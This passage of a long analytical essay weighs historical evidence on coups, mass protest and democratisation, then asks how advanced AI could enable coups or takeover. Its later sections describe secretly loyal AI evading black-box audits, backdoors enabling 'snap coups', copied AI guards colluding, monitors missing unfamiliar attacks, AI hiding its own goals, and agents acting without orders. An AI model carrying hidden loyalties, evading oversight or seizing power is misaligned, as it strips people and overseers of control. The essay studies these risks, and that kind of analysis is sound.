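| Successful coup during a campaign | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Failed coup during a campaign | +2.3 | +2.2 |

The best results come when the coup fails. A ruler who has just survived one can't be sure of his army, so ordering it to attack a crowd is dangerous. He may also promise reforms to win new supporters. Officers who have just taken power, by contrast, have shown that enough of the army will obey them. Over about four years, the predicted changes total a gain of roughly 6 points after a failed coup with crowds and a loss of roughly 2 points after a successful coup without them.

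In countries that weren't yet democracies, a mass campaign did more good when a successful coup took place during it. But when the data include democracies, the coup cancels nearly all of the campaign's benefit. That result averages democracies with non-democracies, so the effect in democracies alone is probably worse.

Koehler and Albrecht are less hopeful, even about dictatorships. They studied coups that military leaders carry out during mass uprisings, which they call "conservative rollback coups", and found that instability and illiberal politics follow. Both findings could be true, because Dahl and Gleditsch measured the direction of change. A country can improve a great deal, for example from −7 to −1 on the Polity index, and still not be a democracy.

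The officers' rank may also matter. Coups from the top of the army are the most likely to succeed, but according to Albrecht and colleagues, they mostly rearrange the ruling group and rarely open the way to democracy. Successful coups from the lower and middle ranks sometimes lead to democracy.

Crowds may have lost some of their power as well. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) examines mass campaigns for democracy between 1900 and 2019, with or without a coup. The campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to about 2014, with no detectable effect before or after. In a test of how much this result depends on a few cases, about ten failures since 2010 had to be changed to successes before the recent decline largely disappeared.

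This is a problem for Chenoweth's explanation that movements now fail because they are smaller and less organised. In Dahl and colleagues' data, campaigns shrank during the years when more of them succeeded and grew again after 2010, and the share with coordinated leaders followed the same pattern. Changes in repression don't fit the timing either. The researchers think the change in success rates probably comes from how ruling elites and foreign powers respond to protest, but they have examples of this and no good measurements. If they are right, a crowd helps most when the ruler's foreign allies have stopped protecting him, and protesters have little control over that.

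### Trade and investors

Soldiers who seize power can't force foreigners to buy the country's exports. Powell and Chacha (2017) argue in *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization* that this gives a junta in a modern trading economy a reason to leave quickly, even if no foreign government threatens to cut off aid.

One study looked at successful coups against dictatorships between 1950 and 2010 and checked whether each country was a democracy three years later. With other factors at typical values, the chance of democracy was 9 per cent for a country at the 20th percentile for trade and 45 per cent for one at the 80th. The chance was also higher, by a similar amount, in countries whose economies made many complex products. Private investment had no clear effect.

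These estimates control for income, the Cold War and how democratic the region was. But Powell and Chacha measured the total value of trade rather than its share of the economy. A country with a large economy can trade a lot without depending on trade, so some of the effect may come from the size of the economy.

Some juntas also tolerated heavy economic damage. After Thailand's coup in 2014, factory output and the currency fell, and the junta reshuffled its cabinet but kept power for another five years. In Egypt, investors brought a growing number of legal claims against the new government. The Egyptian army owns businesses that make products ranging from household goods to weapons, so it can profit from ruling even when other companies suffer.

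### Organised movements before and after the change

A protest movement that forms within a week may bring down a president but have no one who can negotiate with the generals. In 1984 the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that mass movements had seldom, if ever, created lasting democracies. Mohammad Ali Kadivar tested this claim in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018), using data on 112 new democracies in 80 countries. He found that the longer people had mobilised without arms before a democracy began, the more likely it was to survive.

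Kadivar thinks a long struggle forces people to build organisations. These organisations give the new government experienced leaders and ties to ordinary citizens, and can resist it if it abuses its power. His main example is South Africa, where unions, churches and neighbourhood groups had spent years opposing apartheid. In *The Long March*, Kadivar and two co-authors found that long mobilisation predicts how much power citizens have in a new democracy.

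Kadivar studied only countries that had become democracies, so his result can't show whether a long campaign makes a country more likely to become one. *The Best Chance for Democratic Success* (2023), a review of his later book, objects that he doesn't explain exceptions such as Portugal, which had only a short mobilisation and then decades of stable democracy.

Outcomes also depend on whether people stay mobilised after the old ruler has gone. Pinckney found that moving from very low to very high mobilisation during the transition raised a country's democracy score by almost 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about twice the difference in 2016 between Venezuela, a dictatorship, and Malawi, a flawed semi-democracy. Protesters who stay organised can hold both the old elite and their own former leaders to their promises. But the causation may also run the other way, because a government that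 is becoming more democratic lets more people protest.

Pinckney adds that movements need restraint. Groups that have learned to shut down a capital can use the same skills to stop a new parliament from working whenever they lose a vote. He calls this "street radicalism" and advises movements to avoid extreme tactics, take their disputes to the new institutions and leave a place in politics for some people from the old regime. The last piece of advice fits other researchers' finding that rulers fight harder when they expect prison or death. Much of Pinckney's evidence comes from 128 interviews about the transitions in Nepal, Zambia and Brazil.

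In an earlier thesis, *Winning Well* (2014), Pinckney argued that nonviolent movements' victories through negotiation or an election led to more democracy and less violence than victories through a coup. He judged that the transition in Yemen, where the president had negotiated his departure, was going much better than Egypt's, but warned that it was still early. Three months later, rebels captured Yemen's capital, and a civil war followed.

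### Earlier democracy and strong rivals

Countries that have been democracies before are more likely to become democracies again, especially after a short dictatorship, according to research that Dahl and colleagues cite. Former parties and judges may still be around, and voters remember how elections work. None of the studies here gives an effect size that can be compared with the effects of trade or crowds. Portugal became a democracy after 48 years of dictatorship, so a recent democratic past isn't necessary.

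Researchers have done even less to measure whether strong rivals can hold a winner to a promise. In Michael Miller's account, insecure rulers shared power because they couldn't keep all of it. Dahl and Gleditsch similarly suggest that competing elites may accept elections as a compromise, but they don't test this separately. Most coup leaders have reason to feel insecure, since fewer than half stay in power for two years.

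Rival armed groups can also start a war. In Sudan, a mass uprising led to the removal of President Omar al-Bashir in 2019, and the generals promised a transition to democracy. The army and a powerful paramilitary force seized full control together in 2021, then began fighting each other in 2023. The war has displaced more than 15 million people, according to *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Sudan had large crowds and two armed groups that could not easily defeat each other, but neither group had a way to restrain the other without fighting.

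### Portugal and Egypt

The Portuguese coup of April 1974 was mainly the work of captains and majors who wanted to end the country's colonial wars in Africa. Democracy wasn't their original aim. Crowds filled the streets to celebrate, but for the next year and a half nobody knew who would end up in charge, and many people feared that officers allied with the Communist Party would set up a new dictatorship.

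In April 1975, Portuguese voters elected an assembly to write a constitution, and the Communists won only about an eighth of the vote. Large anti-communist rallies that summer strengthened the moderate officers, who defeated a left-wing revolt in November. The country elected its first parliament under the new constitution in 1976, though a council of officers kept some power over legislation until 1982.

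The Egyptian protests of June 2013 may have been among the largest in history. But the protesters wanted the army to remove Mohamed Morsi, who had won the country's first free presidential election. Morsi's supporters were demonstrating too. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the head of the armed forces, led the coup. Egypt counts as a disaster by the standard used here because of the mass killing that followed.

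Crowds supported the coups in both Portugal and Egypt, and neither country had much experience of democracy. But Portugal's officers overthrew a dictatorship and were divided among themselves, so each side needed public support. Egypt's army was united under its commander, and its main opponents had no comparable force. Western European governments and parties also helped Portugal's moderates, while Gulf states gave Egypt's new rulers money.

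The most important difference may be what each crowd wanted after the coup. In Portugal, the moderate parties demanded elections they expected to win. Many Egyptians who supported the coup feared the party that had just won an election, so they had less reason to press the army for another one soon.

### Niger in 2010 and 2023

In 2009, Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, carried out a self-coup by dissolving parliament and the constitutional court and extending his time in office. Soldiers arrested him in February 2010. Their junta, led by Major Salou Djibo, barred its own members from running for office, held a referendum on a new constitution, and handed power to an elected president in April 2011.

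In July 2023 Niger's presidential guard, under General Tchiani, arrested the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Tchiani began a five-year term as president in 2025 without an election. If he serves all of it, Niger will not meet the five-year limit for a good outcome.

Many conditions were the same in both years. Niger was very poor, relied heavily on foreign aid and had held competitive elections before. Its army had carried out several coups. Both times, crowds in the capital cheered the soldiers, and African organisations and Western donors condemned the coup. None of these conditions can explain the different results by itself.

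One difference between the 2010 and 2023 coups was whom the soldiers had overthrown. A new election solved the problem they had complained about in 2010, but in 2023 it could have returned the party they had just removed, which might have put them on trial. The 2023 junta also had allies. Mali and Burkina Faso already had military governments, and they and Niger formed an alliance and left ECOWAS, the West African bloc that was pressing them to restore civilian rule, as UNDP describes. A growing jihadist insurgency gave Tchiani another argument for delay.

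In these four cases, mid-ranking officers who overthrew a ruler with no right to be in office gave up power, and security chiefs who overthrew an elected president kept it. This pattern fits Albrecht and colleagues' finding about rank, but it doesn't always hold. Nasser was a colonel, and he ruled Egypt for many years.

### Which conditions would a prevention plan meet?

The table compares three plans: a pivotal act by one team, a coalition of democracies that uses a decisive advantage, and sabotage under MAIM. The last three columns are judgements about how each plan would probably work.

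| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Pivotal act | Coalition | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds demanding democracy | Fairly strong for dictatorships, weak for democracies and since 2014 | No | Not in the countries it coerces | No |
| Dependence on trade and investors | Moderate | At first, but perhaps not after winning | Yes, though less as its lead grows | Yes |
| Long, organised movement beforehand | Moderate, mainly for how long democracy lasts | No | Only existing parties and unions at home | No |
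| Continued public pressure afterwards | Moderate, but the cause is unclear | Only if the team has to listen | Yes, at home | Yes, in democracies |
| Restraint towards the losers | Weak, mostly from case studies | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Earlier democracy | Moderate, with no agreed effect size | In some countries | Yes, among members | In some countries |
| Rivals who can enforce a promise | Weak, mostly theory and cases | No | No, if the advantage is decisive | Yes, while sabotage works |

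MAIM does better at preserving rivals, partly because it isn't meant to produce a winner. Most of the other conditions matter less to it for the same reason. A treaty like MIRI's draft would also preserve rivals among its members, but a country that refused to join would have little power to hold the members to their promises.

Nobody can choose a country's history, and a team that needs secrecy can't spend years building a mass movement. It might be able to call up a crowd at the last moment, but a crowd invited for one purpose is a poor substitute for an organisation that can oppose whoever invited it. In 2017 Zimbabwe's army encouraged people to demonstrate against President Robert Mugabe when he at first refused to resign. The ruling party stayed in power after he left, and soldiers shot at protesters the following year.

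A team can decide in advance how it will treat the losers. It can also create rivals, for example by giving several governments a share of control over its AI, so that it can't act without their consent. That would make a promise to hand over power much more believable. But any of those governments could then block the pivotal act, and advocates want a unilateral act because they don't expect governments to agree. Advocates could require consent only for what the team does after the act, but then nobody could stop the team from carrying out the act itself, which is the most dangerous part.

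A coalition has more choice. It could keep its courts and elections strong, stay open to trade, and avoid becoming so powerful that no outsider could check it. But limiting its strength would also make its threats less effective, so it would have to choose between being able to force its rivals to stop and leaving them able to restrain it.

### How well do the conditions predict?

Many good outcomes happen without the conditions that favour them. Of the 132 changes of regime in Pinckney's data that ended in democracy, 74 (56 per cent) didn't begin with nonviolent resistance, because many more changes of regime began without it than with it. Powell and Chacha's estimate implies that about one in eleven coups in countries with little trade leads to a democracy within three years.

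Failures are common even when the conditions look good. Twenty of Pinckney's 78 nonviolent transitions didn't end in democracy, and in his earlier data major political violence followed more than a quarter of successful nonviolent campaigns. When trade was high, more than half of the coups against dictatorships had not led to democracy three years later. Successful transitions may not last either. About half of the democracies that emerge after coups fail within ten years, according to figures from Miller that Dahl and Gleditsch quote.

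A country that met several of these conditions might do much better, but none of these studies tests all of them together. Multiplying the separate effects would overstate their combined effect, because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a country that trades a lot is also more likely to have large cities and strong unions, which make mass movements easier to organise.

The studies are less useful for understanding disasters, because nearly all of them measure democracy rather than killing. Cambodia and Vietnam both met almost none of the conditions when communists won wars there in the same month of 1975, but the Vietnamese communists killed far fewer people. Failing to meet the conditions is a good reason to expect no free elections, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a new government will commit mass murder.

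Two recent coups will provide a small test of Dahl and Gleditsch's argument. In Madagascar in October 2025, soldiers took power during mass protests, and the new government promised a new constitution and elections by 2027. In Guinea-Bissau a month later, senior officers took power after a dispute within the elite, without a mass movement. UNDP finds similar weaknesses in both countries' courts and public institutions. If Dahl and Gleditsch are right, Madagascar has the better chance of becoming more democratic.

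## Whether advanced AI changes the pattern

Coup plotters have always needed other people's help. Advocates of force can argue that this is why so many coups failed, and that a team with powerful AI wouldn't have the problem. Their opponents can argue that needing help also led some coup leaders to give up power, and that a team that needed nobody would keep it. On either argument, the more completely AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order, the less relevant the historical record would be.

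### A coup without supporters

The fullest account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI better than the top human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuading, and able to control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. They think a small group, or just one person, could then take over even a stable democracy.

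Today even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems could do the same work while being loyal to one person, and this could happen without anyone planning a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a country under threat of war rushes to buy robot soldiers. Its military trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't settle which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would obey an illegal order.

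Davidson added in episode 46 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that it might be legal to program an American robot army to obey the president. The framers of the US Constitution wanted to limit the president's control over the military, but they wrote no rules for robots.

The loyalty could also be secret. Once AI does most of the work of building AI, a chief executive could order it to build a next generation that seemed to serve everyone but was loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might end up designing or running an army's drones. Inspectors testing the drones would be looking for tampering that had happened years earlier in another organisation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small test models hidden loyalties. Black-box audits mostly missed them, but checks of the training data caught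 them.

A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves. Rising costs could leave only one or two leading projects, and a project whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead. Fewer of its employees would need access to the AI once it did their jobs. Those who still had access could use it to hack the army's robots, or to design new weapons and build them in automated factories before anyone noticed.

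Exclusive access to advanced AI would also make traditional coups easier. In another scenario, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army relies on and use it to tell every commander at once that the coup already has broad support. The plotters Singh studied had to capture a radio station to send that message, and listeners could doubt it.

The dangers can also combine. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a US government project to develop superintelligence, run by a man named Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has all later systems made secretly loyal to him, and the army buys them. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. This is roughly Aschenbrenner's government project, except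 that its leader uses it to seize power. Reeves seems to believe he is preventing a disaster.

### Who could still refuse

Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need to control only 10 per cent of an automated army if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The plotter wouldn't have to persuade those robots of anything, whereas human commanders in that position watch one another and guess who will win.

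Advanced AI would help insiders most. Heads of state, senior commanders and company executives are best placed to decide whom an AI obeys, and elite officers already succeed in about three-quarters of their coup attempts. Protesters would lose the most, because nonviolent campaigns win largely when workers strike and soldiers change sides. AI workers wouldn't strike, and robot soldiers would have no relatives among the protesters. Future campaigns would then succeed far less often than past ones, which had a 53 per cent success rate.

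Other institutions may not fill the gap. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to check how a government uses AI. The companies that supply the AI often can't check either, because their contracts forbid them to keep the data.

AI could also make coups harder. Human soldiers often join a coup because they expect it to win, even if they know it is illegal. Robots trained to obey the law would refuse to join even a coup they expected to succeed. Forethought therefore wants developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. But a law-abiding robot army would also have defended Portugal's dictatorship against the captains who overthrew it in 1974. Davidson accepts that obedience to the law could make the existing order too hard to change. He thinks anyone who automates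 an army is deciding in advance, perhaps without noticing, whom it will support in a constitutional crisis.

An AI that followed Forethought's rules, which forbid illegal hacking, would be useless for most pivotal acts, because disabling other companies' chips would be illegal almost everywhere. A team planning a pivotal act would therefore have to build an AI without these limits, and anyone who gained control of that AI could use it for a coup. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a superintelligence that could forcibly stop all other AI programmes would also make "snap coups" possible. A single engineer might carry one out by hiding a backdoor in the system.

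### Fewer reasons to share power

Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. The government couldn't run Ghana without those people, but with advanced AI, the officers might have been able to replace them.

The same change would weaken most of the other pressures that made past winners share power. A government that can fund itself with taxes from a few AI companies has less need to keep taxpayers content, like a government funded by oil. A ruler with automated factories might eventually need little foreign trade or aid. Rivals within the ruling group would also matter less, because he could replace his supporters with AI after they had helped him win. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said a country would no longer need healthy and empowered citizens to stay competitive. If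 he is right, democracies would lose one of their main practical advantages over dictatorships.

An AI-enabled coup could still begin with little violence. Davidson expects a president with robot soldiers to use no more force than necessary, because he would want people to see his rule as legitimate. The robots might just send protesters home. But if the president later ordered them to kill people, there would be nobody to refuse the order the way the Serbian police did in 2000. The robots would refuse only if their designers had built them to.

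Vietnam's army removed the Khmer Rouge from power, but foreign armies might not be able to stop someone who seized power in the country with the best AI. Forethought fears that such a country might go on to dominate all the others. AI systems could also keep pursuing the ruler's aims indefinitely, whereas even the Soviet Communist Party ruled for only about 74 years.

All this takes more automation than a new ruler might have. A team that controlled a few data centres would still depend on others for electricity, spare parts and building maintenance for some time after it won. Those others would have their best chance to hold the team to a promise during that period, and the team would know it.

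Forethought proposes keeping the old restraints in new forms. It recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several independent companies supply the military's AI. Autonomous weapons would have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Auditors would see a model's training data and code, and developers would share their strongest systems with several outside groups, or at least let those groups monitor how the systems are used.

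Some of these proposals conflict with forceful prevention. Sharing the strongest AI with independent groups would make a coup harder, but it would also reduce the lead that a pivotal act or a coalition depends on. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a single project could reduce other dangers, such as racing and theft. They would accept one only if it were necessary to reduce those dangers and had oversight from courts, legislatures and ideally allied countries.

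### When the guards are copies of each other

Checks on power could fail even if no person wanted a coup. A large human conspiracy is fragile because any member may report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004 per cent. Now suppose the plotters are 1,000 AI workers copied from only five models, and all copies of a model make the same choice. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none does is about 95 per cent.

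Copies of one model tend to share its faults, so if an AI sabotages its developer's work, the copies guarding it may be inclined to do the same. Competition between companies might help, but a handful of models could agree to share power, as small groups of people often do. They might also take power without an agreement. Hernán Cortés fought other Spaniards during his conquest of the Aztec Empire, and the conquerors of Peru fought a civil war among themselves, but the Spanish still won in both places.

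People might also be unable to tell what the AIs are doing. If one AI accused another of planning an uprising and neither could offer evidence that a person could check, the accusation would be of little use. If developers reward an AI monitor for catching attacks they recognise, the monitor has no reason to report an attack they wouldn't recognise.

Coups have become much rarer since the mid-1960s even though the world has changed enormously, so the speed of change can't be their main cause. This weakens a more historical version of the argument, which is that wars and coups often follow economic and technological upheaval, so AI might bring a century's worth of coups if it packs a century of change into a few years.

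Copying has advantages for defenders too. Developers can test one model thousands of times in invented situations, which nobody can do with a general. If the model is reliably honest, every copy will be too. The risk is greatest when everything depends on a few models that nobody has tested properly, which could easily happen to a team rushing to carry out a pivotal act.

### Reasons for doubt

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He thought it quite likely that a few companies would gain enormous power and that their leaders would want more. He was less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, or that it would work, and he suggested a chance of about 40 per cent for each of these two steps. Multiplied together, they give 16 per cent, and he wondered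 whether his original estimate should be higher.

The plan might fail partly because a hidden loyalty can be discovered years later. A company might hide a model's loyalty from every existing test, and someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. The company's executives would have to accept that risk before they gained anything. A president who openly demands loyal robots has less to hide, which is partly why Davidson thinks governments might find this easier than companies.

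Real armies are also much more complicated than a robot force run by a single AI. Hundreds of AI systems may run hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security officers reviewing the designs. A plotter would have to make enough of these systems controllable without anyone noticing. Davidson said he didn't know how hard this would be, but that it might be very hard.

Another problem, raised by AXRP host Daniel Filan, is that an AI that can hide its loyalty to its developer from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from the developer. Davidson replied that the developer could teach the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping stricter tests that the AI had never seen. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors did, and that fear of misalignment would make a sensible person hesitate. The same fear should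 restrain people who favour a pivotal act, since they consider alignment extremely difficult, but it may not, because they also believe that waiting is deadly.

In the more recent *Paths to extreme power concentration*, forum author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

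These numbers are mostly intuition put through a simple model, but the reasoning behind them is useful. If governments can usually stop a company, a private pivotal act is less likely to succeed, because the team would have to get past its own government and then all the others. Amodei could cite the danger from autocracies to support his coalition. His critics could answer that the other large route begins with heads of government and AI companies working together, and a coalition would bring them together.

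### Would the AI stay within its orders?

Coup leaders can be fairly sure that their soldiers aren't planning to take over the world themselves, but they may not be able to be as sure about AI. Forethought warns that someone might stage a successful coup with AI that only appears loyal, and that the AI might then take power for itself. The same could happen to a team that stopped every rival in order to prevent an AI takeover.

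Armies also face a more ordinary version of the problem, since an AI can exceed its orders without wanting power. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can already act without orders. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, examines alignment as a national security problem. China's army is also looking to use large language models in its command and intelligence systems, so a crisis could involve two armies that each depend on AI they don't fully understand.

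Ajeya Cotra, who investigated that attack, thinks such a swarm could eventually gain full control of an AI company and of the systems it builds next. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the swarm could seize military power. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) presents her account and argues against it. Steckler takes the incidents seriously but doubts that they are early signs of AI overthrowing governments by force, which he considers much harder than many people suggest. He worries more about poorly controlled AI in military settings, where it could do great damage without taking over.

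Steckler's doubts also apply to plans that use force. If seizing military power is very hard for a swarm of rogue AI agents, it is probably hard for an obedient AI too, which makes a pivotal act less likely to succeed. Anyone whose plan relies on an AI strong enough to disarm the world has to accept that the same AI would be very dangerous if it disobeyed.

The team's orders could cause trouble if the AI has to interpret them. "Destroy these chips" is fairly clear, but "prevent anyone from building dangerous AI" requires the AI to decide what counts as dangerous, how much surveillance is justified and what to do to people who resist. The team could keep those decisions for itself, but then the AI would have to wait for people who think far more slowly than it does. Soares wants the team to make no lasting decisions, but an AI enforcing a ban for years would be making some of them every day.

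### Stopping a foreign country

Nearly all the rates so far are for people who tried to take over their own country. Stopping a foreign AI programme is a different task, and the closest large set of cases is regime change imposed from abroad.

In a 2016 article for *The Washington Post*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 72 American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Sixty-six were covert, and 26 of those (39 per cent) brought a US-backed government to power. The method made a big difference. The United States secretly interfered in elections in 16 countries, and the parties it supported won about three-quarters of the time. Nine of the 14 coups it sponsored succeeded. It supported armed groups in 36 cases, and only five of those governments fell.

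These results closely resemble the domestic record, in which insiders often win and armed rebels usually lose. They probably overstate the chances that a plan against a major AI power would succeed. Most of the targets were much weaker than the United States, and the rebels it supported in Soviet Ukraine and Tibet were defeated. An AI lead might improve the odds, though a nuclear-armed target could still retaliate.

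O'Rourke found that countries tended to become less democratic and more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing after the United States toppled their governments. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten's *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) compared countries where foreigners had imposed a new regime with similar countries where they hadn't. On average, the intervention did little for democracy, and replacing only the leader didn't help. Interveners who also built democratic institutions sometimes succeeded, mostly in countries that were already fairly rich, were ethnically homogeneous or had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the famous successes. China is much richer than Afghanistan was in 2001, but nobody is likely to occupy it for years to rebuild its institutions.

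A coalition would mainly want the new government, democratic or not, to keep AI development stopped, and that is also hard to arrange. In a 2016 study, Downes and O'Rourke found that installing a new leader abroad seldom improves relations between the two countries, because the leader also has to satisfy people at home. Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power in Congo in 1997. He ordered their troops out the next year, and both countries were soon at war with him.

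Most prevention plans don't require regime change. Under MAIM, a state only has to wreck a rival's project. That may be much easier than overthrowing the rival's government, but a government left in place can rebuild, so the saboteur has to be ready to sabotage the project again. The 39 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to sabotage, and this record doesn't provide a better one.

### Comparing the risks

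Someone deciding whether to use force needs to compare it with the best peaceful alternative, such as a serious attempt at a treaty, rather than with doing nothing. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe under that alternative. Let *s* be the chance that the forceful act succeeds, and *c* the risk of catastrophe if it does, for example because the team's AI is misaligned or the winners set up a permanent dictatorship. If the act fails, the risk is *q* + *d*, where *d* is the extra danger from frightened rivals, retaliation or war.

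The total risk with force is *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × (*q* + *d*). This is lower than *q* only if *s*(*q* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *s*)*d*. In words, the chance of success times the benefit of succeeding has to exceed the chance of failure times the extra harm of failing.

Suppose that *q* is 30 per cent, *c* is 20 per cent and *d* is 5 percentage points. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If the act is as likely to succeed as a typical coup (50 per cent), the total risk is 27.5 per cent, slightly lower than under the peaceful alternative. If it is as likely to succeed as an armed campaign (26 per cent), the total risk is 31.1 per cent, slightly higher. The two options carry equal risk when the chance of success is one in three.

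The result depends at least as much on what happens after success. The table keeps *q* at 30 per cent and *d* at 5 points. Its middle column uses a 40 per cent chance of success, close to O'Rourke's rate for covert regime change.

| Risk after success (*c*) | Total risk if *s* = 26% | Total risk if *s* = 40% | Total risk if *s* = 50% | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
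| 10% | 28.5% | 25% | 22.5% | 20% |
| 20% | 31.1% | 29% | 27.5% | 33% |
| 25% | 32.4% | 31% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 33.7% | 33% | 32.5% | Force can't break even |

Advanced AI could raise both the chance of success, *s*, and the risk after success, *c*, because a team that can ignore everyone else is more likely to win and has no pressure to share power afterwards. If AI raised *s* from 50 to 80 per cent and *c* from 20 to 28 per cent, the total risk would rise slightly, from 27.5 to 29.4 per cent.

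History provides some evidence about *s*, though from acts quite unlike disabling the world's AI projects. It also helps with the political part of *c*, since it shows what kinds of government follow a seizure of power and how often they kill. It gives only hints about *d*. Failed coups usually left the old regime in place, but none of them involved a country that thought it was about to lose its influence over the future. We can't use history to estimate *q*, or the chance that the team's own AI is misaligned.

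Yudkowsky's case depends mostly on *q*. If the risk under the best peaceful alternative is 95 per cent and the risk after a successful act is 50 per cent, *d* can't be more than 5 points, and a 10 per cent chance of success is enough to break even. The record of coups hardly matters to someone who accepts those numbers. Critch would dispute *q* and object that the formula leaves out the harm that planning to use force does before anyone acts. In the example with a 50 per cent chance of success, force lowers the risk by only 2.5 points, so if the planning alone added 3 points, the overall risk would rise.

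The calculation also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* suggested that if a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevents one by ending the race, it might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. Suppose the 20 per cent risk after success is made up of 5 per cent for AI takeover and 15 per cent for human dictatorship, and *q* is entirely the risk of AI takeover. Counting dictatorship as a tenth as bad lowers *c* to the equivalent of 6.5 per cent, and force then breaks even at a success rate of about 18 per cent instead of 33. But this assumes that the takeover ends the race. A coup in one country would end it only there, and the new ruler might race even harder against other countries.
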